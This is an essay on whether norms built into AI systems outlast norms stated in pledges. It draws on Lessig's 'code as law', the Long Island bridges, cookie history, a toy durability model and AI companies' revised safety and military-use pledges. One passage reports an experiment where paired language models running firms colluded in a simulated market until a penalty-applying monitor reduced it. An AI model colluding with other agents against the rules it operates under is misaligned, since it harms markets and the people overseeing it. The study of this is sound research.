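# Norms Built into AI Systems and Norms Declared in Words: Which Last Longer?

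## What is the difference between stating a norm and building it into a system?

A norm is a shared standard for what a group of actors should or should not do. For example, drivers should stop at red lights, and doctors should not discuss their patients at parties. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed many norms for artificial intelligence (AI), and they can put them into effect in two broad ways. They can declare a norm in a pledge, a set of principles or a company policy, or they can build it into the technology, so that software or hardware steers people and machines toward compliance.

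A declaratory norm, such as a "staff only" sign, is a public statement that works only if people choose to follow it. An embedded norm, such as a locked door, is built into a technical artifact that makes compliance the default or the only option. The artifact's controller is whoever has the practical power to change it. For the door, that is the person who can replace the lock. For an AI system, it may be a developer, a standards body, a chip maker or the holder of the secret keys that approve software updates. Durability depends on who is trying to get around or change the norm, so any claim that a norm will last must take the controller into account. For example, a lock that keeps out burglars does not stop a landlord who can replace it.

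### Four ways to regulate behaviour

The idea that technology can regulate people as rules do owes much to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) names four constraints on a person and illustrates them with smoking. Law stops shops from selling cigarettes to the young. Social norms lead a smoker to ask the other passengers before lighting up in a car. The market sets a price. The fourth constraint is architecture, meaning how people design and build things. For example, a smoker can light a strong-smelling cigarette in fewer places. On the internet the counterpart of architecture is code, meaning both software and hardware, and "code as law" is the thesis that its design regulates behaviour as statutes do. *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage* (Hetcher, 2000), the law professor Steven Hetcher's review of Lessig's first book on the subject, objects to the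 slogan. Hetcher called the literal claim extraordinary, because many legal theorists tie law to what recognised institutions lay down. He did not dispute the weaker reading, that code constrains people whether or not a legislature was involved.

Lessig's "social norms" are only one of four ways to uphold a norm in the wider sense; the others are law, markets and architecture. To stop the theft of car radios, for example, legislators could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car, so that it is useless once stolen. Lessig (1999) points out in *The Law of the Horse* that the four also differ in timing. Courts and disapproving neighbours mostly act after the event, although people also absorb social norms in advance. Prices and architecture constrain people at the moment they act, as when a brick wall blocks a trespasser.

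People choose the norms that are built into a system. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) compares the networks of two universities where Lessig had taught. At Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, only registered machines could connect, and the university could trace what each one did. Chicago's technicians had asked the provost, a free-speech scholar, whether to permit anonymous use, and he had said yes. A Harvard administrator preferred control. Students at both universities experienced the result as simply how the network worked, though in Lessig's view no such design is fixed.

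Legal theorists disagree about whether a rule that nobody can break is still a norm. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) reviews the dispute, with examples such as a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on a set path. For the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, such technology makes some actions possible and others impossible, and no "ought" remains. Mireille Hildebrandt, also a legal theorist, sees in it a separate, technological kind of normativity, which she distinguishes from technology that merely nudges. Ződi and Bódig hold that guidance is normative only while disobedience remains a practical option. That seems right about the driver, who loses the choice once the rule is built into the cart, but someone at the golf club still decides where the carts may go and can keep or abandon the standard.

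### One rule in five forms

An invented rule shows how many steps lie between a sign and a lock: an AI agent must not spend a user's money without confirmation. (An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as finding and booking a flight.)

Suppose the agent's developer publishes the rule as a pledge on its website. The pledge works as long as managers want to honour it and engineers carry it into each new version. Managers can withdraw it in an afternoon by editing the page, though anyone who had kept a copy would notice the edit. If the company left the page alone but stopped checking its agents, a customer would probably be the first to find out, from a bank statement.

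The developer could instead write the rule into a contract, say with a travel company that offers the agent to its own clients. The company would then have to sign any change to the rule, unless the contract lets the developer revise its terms alone. The company would notice an amendment, but the travellers might never see the contract. The contract doesn't change the agent, which can still buy the wrong ticket, and the clause has an effect only when somebody detects the breach and cares enough to pursue it.

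The rule could also go into an agent protocol, a shared technical format that agents use to communicate with shops, payment services or one another. Every purchase message would then include a field recording whether the user had confirmed. The rule would work only if the agent's developer filled in the field honestly and the shop checked it. The standards body that maintains the protocol could redefine or drop the field, but the protocol's users would see the new version. A shop could ignore the field and complete the sale anyway, and few people outside the shop would know. Although the rule is in code, compliance is still voluntary, much as it is with robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages.

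Developers can also train a model, adjusting the weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) until the agent tends to stop and ask before it pays. According to the *o3 cua system card*, OpenAI's safety document for a model that operates a computer, the company aims to have the model ask for confirmation before it submits a purchase or sends an email. This doesn't require the shop's cooperation, but the user has to read the question and not just click it away. The developer, or anyone else who has a copy of the weights, can weaken the habit with further training without changing any public text. Users might notice that the agent asks less often, but an outsider could establish this only by running the same purchases many times before and after the change. Training also produces only a tendency, so an agent that asks 99 times in 100 will still sometimes spend money without asking.

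Finally, a payment company could set its servers to reject any order that lacks a code from the user's phone. This would work whatever the agent or the shop is inclined to do, but only if the payment company cooperates and the agent has no other way to pay, such as a gift-card balance. The company can switch the check off, perhaps by changing one line in a configuration file. People notice the check while it runs because it rejects orders. Its removal would be harder to notice, because confirmed purchases would still go through and only an unconfirmed charge would reveal the change.

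The scale from the pledge to the payment server has no point where stating the norm stops and building it in begins. As the rule moves along that scale, fewer people have to choose to comply at each purchase, but someone still controls every version. Changes to the rule don't become easier to see either, because retraining can leave almost no evidence, while editing a pledge leaves plain evidence.

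### Gates and fines

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact, have older terms for part of this scale. Regimentation makes it impossible to violate a norm, while enforcement allows violations but detects and punishes them. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues use a railway station as an example in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. Gates that keep travellers without tickets off the platform are regimentation. Fines are enforcement, since they come afterwards and only if the system can detect who has not paid.

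They then build both into a small programming language. In their example program, one line classes a passenger on the platform without a ticket as a violation, and another sets a fine of ten euros for it. For a passenger who boards the train without a ticket, the program uses a special violation mark. Before an action takes effect, the system works out what state would follow and blocks the action if that state would carry the special mark. The programmer switches from fining a violation to preventing it by writing a different symbol.

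*Governing Governance* (2017) lists two drawbacks of gates. Somebody must be able to build the barrier, and the barrier makes no exception for a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a payment server that refuses every unconfirmed order would refuse to renew a user's health insurance while she is unconscious in hospital and cannot confirm it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that it is often difficult or impossible to regiment every action. Many norms therefore have to be enforced instead, and enforcement is only as effective as its monitoring.

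A trained habit fits neither term well, because it does not make a violation impossible and does not require anyone to punish the agent afterwards. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a general shift in this direction among designers of agents built on language models, who rely less on punishment after an act and more on guidance before it and on the model's correction of its own output. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, separates disposition, which training shapes, from permission, which a check at the moment of action decides regardless of what the agent is inclined to do. In his proposal for buildings that AI agents help to run, each command goes through a physics-based simulation before it reaches the equipment, and a command that breaks the rules does not execute. He concedes that the simulation can be wrong,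 so somebody has to govern it too.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how much the threat of a penalty adds to a bare instruction. Pairs of language models ran competing firms in a simulated market. Each firm decided how much of several goods to produce, and the two could profit by dividing the goods between them. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half of 90 runs. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program watched the market and applied penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The program never rewrote a firm's decision, so it worked as enforcement rather than as a gate.

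A companion paper by Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, uses a grammar from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a norm states what actors ought to do and a rule adds an "or else". The paper groups model training with norms. The experiment supports both papers' emphasis on the "or else", within limits. A sentence in a prompt differs greatly from a company's public pledge, and the experimenters kept the penalties on throughout the governed runs. They measured obedience but did not test whether anyone would have kept paying for the monitor.

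### How people come to share a norm

A gate can make people comply without agreeing. The best-known account of how agreement spreads comes from international relations, where Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade an initial group of states. Once enough states have adopted the norm, seldom fewer than a third, a cascade begins, and others join because they want legitimacy, conformity or esteem, often without domestic pressure. Many norms never reach this tipping point. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years, until 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

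Finnemore and Sikkink's three stages do not include embedding in technology. The closest process they describe is institutionalisation, the writing of a norm into specific international rules and organisations, which settles what counts as a violation. They find that this usually precedes the cascade, though with suffrage the cascade came first. The timing of embedding is at least as flexible. A town that puts speed bumps outside a school is reinforcing a norm that most drivers already accept, but embedding can also come before acceptance. The Chicago provost did not have to persuade a third of the university before his technicians built anonymity into the network, and a payment company could require confirmations tomorrow, before the public had formed any view of what agents may buy.

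An accepted norm and an imposed one can look identical from outside, since everybody complies with both. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms partly in what actors feel obliged to explain. When the United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against the weapon. If nobody can break a rule, nobody has to explain breaking it, so this kind of evidence is missing. The difference would probably show only when the controller removed the block. Users who had come to regard confirmation as their due would protest, while those who had merely put up with it might be relieved.

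In AI, the place where a norm is embedded largely determines who controls it. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a study of agent systems, sorts earlier designs by where enforcement happens: in a model's weights, in programmable rails around its inputs and outputs, or in a policy program outside the model. More broadly, there are three main places to embed a norm. Model training puts it into the weights, which the developer is the first to hold. Agent protocols put it into the formats that agents must share with shops, payment services and other agents to work with them. Compute infrastructure, the chips and data centres on which models run, can hold a norm in hardware, for instance as a limit on where a chip will operate.

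## Why might a norm in code outlast a promise, and why might it not?

Norms built into a system may last longer because they are harder to change. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) reports that Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked on the New York official Robert Moses's Long Island parkways, said Moses knew that people could change legislation, but "you can't change a bridge after it's up". A legislature can repeal a statute by passing another, but raising a bridge means closing the road and paying for new concrete. Much of the theory about built-in norms depends on how closely software resembles a bridge in this respect.

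### Heavy keys and rules that run themselves

The French sociologist Bruno Latour put the argument in the title of a 1991 essay, "Technology Is Society Made Durable". One of his examples is a hotel manager whose guests keep walking off with their room keys. Some guests return the key when the manager asks, and a few more do so when he puts up a notice. He then attaches a heavy weight to each key. Guests now return it because it is a nuisance to carry, whatever they think of the rule, and Keymolen observes that the owner can trust them with it more easily. The weight keeps working even when a guest has forgotten the request and the manager is not there to repeat it.

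The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, explains that for Latour the power of a thing depends on what people combine it with. A stiff automatic door holds up a furniture mover, but also a millionaire carrying boxes. The heavy key likewise depends on a staffed front desk and a hotel that still uses metal keys. Many hotels have since switched to plastic cards or digital keys on a phone, so the rule about handing in keys lost its purpose and nobody had to repeal it.

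The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a technical arrangement can settle a political question. Some technologies, such as nuclear power, seemed to him to require a particular kind of authority to run them. With others, a designer chooses among several workable arrangements, and so decides who benefits. That choice becomes hard to change once people have bought the equipment and formed habits around it. Winner compared such choices to founding legislation that lasts for generations.

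Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor, applied similar thinking to computer networks in 1998 under the name Lex Informatica. *From codex to code* (Acorroni, 2025) notes that Lessig credits Reidenberg with the founding idea behind code as law. Reidenberg pointed out that technical rules can execute themselves. If a court orders an internet provider to block a website, someone at the company has to obey and someone else has to check. A network filter blocks the site every time a request arrives.

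Self-execution protects a norm against neglect. A pledge can fade because staff forget it or new managers never read it, whereas a filter keeps running after the person who installed it has left. But a manager can still decide to switch the filter off. Reidenberg also saw an advantage in how easily designers can customise technical rules, but that is a weakness for anyone who wants a rule to last.

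### The Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example was the bridges that Shapiro had talked about. Robert Caro reports in *The Power Broker*, his 1974 biography of Moses, that Moses told Shapiro to build the bridges over his new parkways too low for buses. This would make it hard for poorer New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, to reach the state park at Jones Beach. Winner argued that some two hundred overpasses had turned one man's prejudice into a lasting inequality, which in time "becomes just another part of the landscape".

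Joerges disputes almost every part of this. He traces Caro's story to two conversations decades after the events, one with Shapiro and the other with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge and found it eleven feet high at the kerb. American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep them out, and higher ones would have cost much more. People without cars could also get to Long Island by rail or by bus on ordinary roads. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable that lists daily buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

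The planning historian Thomas Campanella later collected better measurements. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, he compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and the Southern State's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. These figures count against Joerges's view that Moses did nothing unusual. But they can't establish why he built the bridges so low, as the Manhattan Institute objects. Most of the city people the bridges would have kept out in the 1920s and 1930s were white and working class.

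Durability doesn't depend on the motive. A rule and a row of low bridges both kept buses off the Southern State, but the rule was far easier for a campaigner to challenge. Joerges mentions that bus companies won access to the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon after a long and heated debate. The same victory on the Southern State would have given them permission to use the road, but their buses would not have fit under the bridges. The bridges have also outlived Moses. Ein Habar cites a 2018 news report of a coach that crashed into a Southern State overpass.

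But the bridges restricted traffic on only one road. The buses from Flushing were running to Jones Beach while Moses was still in office, presumably by another route. Joerges concludes that built things get their effects mainly from rules about who may use them, and only rarely from their shape. That conclusion fits a beach with several roads leading to it better than it fits the coach.

### Why software is easier to change than a bridge

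Lessig argued that code can be changed, though "code is law" can sound like a claim that it is permanent. In *The Law of the Horse*, he wrote, "Cyberspace has no nature", meaning that designers could have built it in many other ways and still could. He mocked the habit of treating the network's present form as the only possible one, and called it "is-ism".

Lessig's main example was copyright. In the 1990s many people writing about the internet thought copyright was finished, because anyone could make perfect copies of a digital file for free. Lessig replied that copying was free only because the code allowed it. Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox, had already designed "trusted systems" that would let a publisher sell the right to read a book once, or a hundred times, and enforce the terms automatically. Lessig compared the change to turning aeroplanes into skyscrapers. The law has special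 penalties for stealing planes but none for stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry a skyscraper away. Software could make a digital book just as hard to steal, but the publisher could also change the software to allow free copying again.

Free speech raised the same problem. In the mid-1990s, censorship was difficult because it was hard to find out who was speaking online or where they were. In Lessig's view, this design protected speech more strongly than the First Amendment to the United States Constitution. Yet he expected the protection to disappear, because governments and businesses had reasons to rebuild the network so that they could identify people. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) quotes his reasoning that liberty depends on regulation staying difficult, and new code could make it easy. Changing the First Amendment, a norm declared in words, takes the approval of two-thirds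 of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A declared norm with a demanding amendment procedure can therefore be harder to remove than a norm in software.

Lessig called statutes "East Coast Code" and software "West Coast Code", after Washington and Silicon Valley. In Mayer-Schönberger's summary of the contrast (*Demystifying Lessig*, 2008), legislators usually pass laws slowly, publicly and at some expense, while a company's engineers can change software quickly, without a vote and without telling anyone.

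Even so, Lessig classed software as a kind of architecture, alongside walls and bridges. In 2005 the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, in *Regulation by software*, argued that it belongs in a category of its own, for three reasons. Software is automated, because a program makes its decisions without further human help. It is immediate, because it prevents a forbidden act instead of punishing it later. Walls share both features. Software is also plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any set of rules that they can describe precisely, and in this it is closer to law. Users who run into a software rule may therefore find it as solid as a wall, although the programmer can amend it more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. (Grimmelmann was writing about programs that people write, and a trained model is a different kind of thing.)

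He added that software breaks more suddenly than other forms of regulation. Attackers can exploit its flexibility, and changing a single bit can stop a working program. An embedded norm can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it. Software can also be opaque. The people it governs often can't tell exactly what it permits, and sometimes even experts can't explain what a program did. Users who never knew exactly what was permitted are unlikely to notice when someone changes the rules.

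Other people's code can also undermine a norm built into code. In a 2003 article the law professor Tim Wu described how programmers design software to get around laws they dislike. His main example was peer-to-peer file-sharing, in which users copy music directly from one another's computers. Acorroni quotes him calling it "the most ambitious effort to undermine an existing legal system using computer code". Copyright law had relied on gatekeepers such as record companies and shops, which file-sharing programs bypassed. The law was also weak because many users did not feel that copying was wrong. Wu thought such code could help large, disorganised groups that were badly placed to lobby for legal change.

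Acorroni finds Wu's account too narrow. She points out that code also regulates people's everyday behaviour, and she sees file-sharing as a case where the legal system had failed to adapt. This is a fair objection to Wu's account as a general theory of code, but the danger he identified remains. Suppose one payment company blocks every purchase that a user has not confirmed. If users find the confirmations tiresome, a developer can write an agent that pays through a different company. The block would still work perfectly, but it would apply to fewer and fewer purchases.

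### When a few firms own the code

Lessig thought governments could control code more easily when a few companies owned it. He illustrated this with an imaginary law to keep pornography away from children. Browser makers would have to add a "kids mode" that signals to every website that the user is a minor, without revealing anything else about her. Websites would have to block material that the law defines as harmful to minors. The police could check compliance by running a program that visits sites in kids mode and records what it can access.

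The change would affect millions of parents and website owners, but the crucial order would go to very few people. Two companies made about 90% of browsers at the time, and Lessig remarked that such code writers were "too prominent to hide". They would also have little reason to resist, because the change was trivial to make. The market stayed concentrated for years. Mayer-Schönberger reports that Microsoft's browsers still had a 72% share in August 2008.

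The US Congress had already used this method. It required telephone companies to build digital networks that the police could tap, makers of digital audio recorders to limit serial copying, and makers of televisions to include a chip that let parents block programmes. In 1997 a House committee came within one vote of recommending a ban on distributing encryption software that the police could not unlock.

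Concentrated ownership can make a norm either more or less durable. A norm built into the dominant browser is hard for ordinary users to escape, and it can be adopted without the agreement of hundreds of smaller firms. However, a government that wants to reverse the norm has only one or two companies to order or persuade, so the norm's durability depends heavily on whether those companies can refuse.

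With open code, by contrast, anyone can read and modify the software, so each user controls her own copy. Lessig noted that if a government put a requirement into open software, users could take it out. They could also remove a safeguard that the original developer had added for good reasons. No official can therefore abolish a norm in every copy at once, but nobody can ensure that every copy keeps it either.

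The law professor David Post accepted most of Lessig's description of how code regulates, but disagreed about who should write the rules. Lessig wanted more collective, political decisions, while Post preferred many competing arrangements that people could choose from. One of Post's examples was a blacklist of internet providers that tolerated spam. Other providers could subscribe to the list and automatically delete all email to or from the addresses on it. Lessig disliked these "vigilantes", but Post saw them as activists and thought this was a reasonable way to make policy.

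No one owns the whole network that uses such a blacklist, so a government can't end the boycott by ordering one owner to stop. The list's managers can still change it, and any subscriber can leave. The norm lasts as long as enough providers find it useful, so a single hostile decision is unlikely to end it, but a gradual loss of interest could.

Lessig's deeper worry about government control of code was that voters might not see it. He compared it to a Reagan administration rule for family planning clinics that received federal money. Doctors there could not discuss abortion as a method of family planning, and if a patient asked, they were to say that the subject was outside the programme. Many patients would probably have taken this for the doctor's own advice. Voters can remove a government over a policy they dislike only if they know the government is responsible for it. If officials quietly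 had a company remove a norm from its software, users might likewise think the company had simply updated its product.

### What the history of the cookie suggests

Mayer-Schönberger objects that Lessig makes technological change look far too orderly. In his reading of Lessig, markets drive technology, which then shapes society. He tests this account against the history of the cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise her later.

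In Lessig's version, the browser company Netscape invented cookies in 1994 to make online commerce possible, and commercial pressure then led to more and more tracking. Mayer-Schönberger, who had corresponded with the Netscape engineer in charge of the cookie standard, gives a more complicated history. The engineers wanted websites to be able to keep information from one page to the next. They were concerned about privacy, so cookies were deleted by default when the user closed the browser. Online shops then discovered that they could make cookies last much longer.

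Privacy groups and some users complained, and in 1997 the engineers published a new standard. It said that a browser might ask users, when they closed it, whether to keep the stored information, and that the default "should be 'no'". Browser makers also added tools for managing and refusing cookies. Mayer-Schönberger stresses that no legal threat forced them to act. They also had little to fear from the market, since Netscape and Microsoft dominated it and gave their browsers away, and unhappy users had almost no alternatives.

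The billiard-ball charge is only partly fair, because Lessig says in *The Law of the Horse* that law, norms, markets and architecture all influence one another in ways too complex to describe simply. Mayer-Schönberger is more convincing when he doubts that anyone could have predicted the outcome from commercial incentives. His other example is podcasting. Apple designed the iPod for music that people copied from their CDs. In 2003 a programmer demonstrated a script that downloaded audio files from the internet and moved them to the device. Apple didn't add podcasts to its own software until 2005. Designers often fail to foresee what people will do with a product, including any norm built into it.

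The cookie supports Lessig on the narrower question of whether built-in norms last. The engineers had embedded a privacy norm, that a browser should forget its user when she closes it, and by 1997 they were writing a standard that assumed the norm had failed. Netscape had left the default in place, but web companies had used a setting that Netscape left open to them. The response came from engineers at a few powerful firms, as one would expect if control of the code was concentrated. Mayer-Schönberger presents these engineers' freedom from market pressure as a difficulty for Lessig, but it also means that they could have ignored the complaints. And the new default was a recommendation in a document, with no effect until browser makers chose to adopt it.

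The complaints mattered even though few users could switch to another shop. Outsiders had noticed what the shops were doing, and the engineers cared what those outsiders thought.

### When would a controller drop a norm?

A simple model can show how much being noticed might matter. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a company controls a norm and reconsiders it once in every period, perhaps every six months. Each time, dropping the norm would bring some benefit, such as a contract that the norm rules out. The company drops the norm if the benefit is greater than the reversal cost:

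reversal cost = engineering cost + (chance of being noticed × reputational loss)

The reputational loss is 100 units if outsiders notice. The benefits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 40, so small temptations are common and large ones rare. The chance that a benefit exceeds a cost C is e^(−C/40).

A public pledge costs nothing to rewrite, but outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing the change. Its reversal cost is 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. The chance that the company drops the pledge in a given period is e^(−90/40), or about 0.105, so its chance of surviving the period is about 0.895. Its half-life, the time by which there is a 50% chance that the company has dropped it, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.895), or about 6.2 periods.

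The same calculation works for a norm in software. Suppose removing it takes 10 units of engineering work. Suppose also that outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing if the company can edit the software silently, and a 90% chance if it publishes a record of every change.

| Form of the norm | Reversal cost | Chance of being dropped per period | Half-life in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | 0 + 90 = 90 | e^(−2.25) ≈ 0.105 | 6.2 |
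| Embedded, silently editable | 10 + 20 = 30 | e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47 | 1.1 |
| Embedded, with public change records | 10 + 90 = 100 | e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.082 | 8.1 |

The embedded norm is more likely to last than the pledge if changes to it are publicly recorded, but far less likely if it can be edited silently. After ten periods, the pledge has about a 33% chance of still being in force, compared with 42% for the embedded norm with public records and about 0.2% for the silently editable one.

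Engineering work can make up for secrecy, but with these numbers the silent version would need an engineering cost of 70 instead of 10 to last as long as the pledge. A concrete bridge might reach that level, unlike a line in a configuration file.

The result also depends on how much people outside the company care about the norm. If the reputational loss were below about 14 units, the silently editable norm would outlast the pledge, because even a modest engineering cost would then deter the company more than publicity would. With no reputational loss at all, the company would drop the pledge at the first opportunity. Embedding is therefore most useful for norms that matter to few people outside the company.

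The pledge's 90% chance of outsiders noticing a reversal applies only to edits to the published text. If the company left the text alone but quietly stopped following it, and outsiders had only a 20% chance of noticing, the reversal cost would fall to 20 and the half-life to about 0.7 periods, shorter than the silent embedded norm's.

The model leaves out legal penalties and the loss of compatibility with other people's systems, though these can make a norm very hard to drop. It treats each period's temptation as independent of the last, whereas a government that wants a norm removed may apply pressure for years. It also assumes that a norm is either kept or dropped. Real controllers can weaken a norm gradually, and outsiders can evade it without the controller's help, as the online shops did with cookies.

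The model also omits any loss to the company from publishing its changes. Mayer-Schönberger cites economists of the Austrian school, who argue that firms innovate partly because they can profit for a time from knowing something that others don't. A company might resist public change records for that reason, even if it had no plan to drop the norm. If the company kept the records itself, outsiders would have to trust that they were complete.

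The most doubtful number is the reputational loss. Setting it at 100, two and a half times the average benefit, assumes that customers, employees or governments will punish a company they catch abandoning a norm. AI companies have openly rewritten their published pledges, and what happened to them afterwards is some evidence of how large that punishment is.

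## What has happened to AI companies' stated pledges?

Since 2024, several leading AI companies have weakened well-known promises about safety and military use, mostly by editing public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came first with a C+. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

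Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, which a different panel might have set higher or lower. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones.

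### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was built from if-then commitments. If a model learned enough biology to help someone make a weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to define them once it knew more.

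The promise to pause followed from this design. Anthropic accepted that it would have to temporarily stop training more powerful models if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary ...", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

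Anthropic ended that commitment on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The commitment had lasted 889 days, and the wording of version 2.2 had lasted 286. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the governance institute GovAI, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

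The main reason Anthropic gives for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

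Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for higher levels also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

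These are serious arguments, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. By its own account, it had hoped that governments and other companies would join in by the time models became much more dangerous, but they hadn't. Anthropic also rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the most trouble, so the promise's 889 days cover only the period before it became hard to keep, and nobody found out whether the company would really have paused.

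People close to the company disagree about how firm the promise ever was. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text specifically mentioned revising key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, or "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times.

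After the change, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now saw all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. A penalty that would make a company regret the decision is harder to find. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers again ranked Anthropic first, while urging it to reverse the change. In September, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering set out a path to a valuation above two trillion dollars, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

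Anthropic may have lost trust or staff in ways that don't appear in a valuation. But a customer who objected to the change would have struggled to find a better alternative, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause pledges. In terms of the earlier model of a company reconsidering a norm, the chance of being noticed was close to 100%, but the reputational loss was still too small to prevent the change.

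Anthropic kept a conditional version of the promise. It will follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also supported a pause that everyone joins. Such promises are almost impossible to break. If four companies each promise to pause provided the other three do, all four can continue without slowing down and still keep their promises. The promises would matter only if somebody could verify that all the companies were ready to stop. The Future of Life Institute also notes that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

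Parts of the old policy have lasted longer. To meet level 3, Anthropic built classifiers that scan users' questions and the model's answers, and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. In version 3.4 of the policy, it still plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic kept a promise it had already turned into working software, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and dropped one about safeguards it hadn't yet built and whose cost it couldn't estimate.

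Not every later edit has weakened the policy. Anthropic revised it four more times between April and July 2026. On 29 April, according to its own log, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve the outside experts who review the company's risk reports.

### Bans on military use

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which became the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon.

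After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, Google published AI principles in June 2018 that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list in February 2025, about six years and eight months later. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on national security, among other things.

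OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy in more general terms that it said were easier to remember and apply. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. Journalists at The Intercept noticed within days that the phrase was gone.

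OpenAI still had a rule against weapons, but armed forces could now be its customers. People can easily overlook this kind of narrowing if they ask only whether a pledge is still in force.

Google's ban lasted far longer than Anthropic's pause commitment, possibly because Google gave up less by keeping it for most of that time. Armies had fewer uses for AI models in 2018 than in 2025. Both companies gave competition as a reason for changing their pledges, though Anthropic meant rival developers and Google meant rival countries.

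### Promises too vague to break

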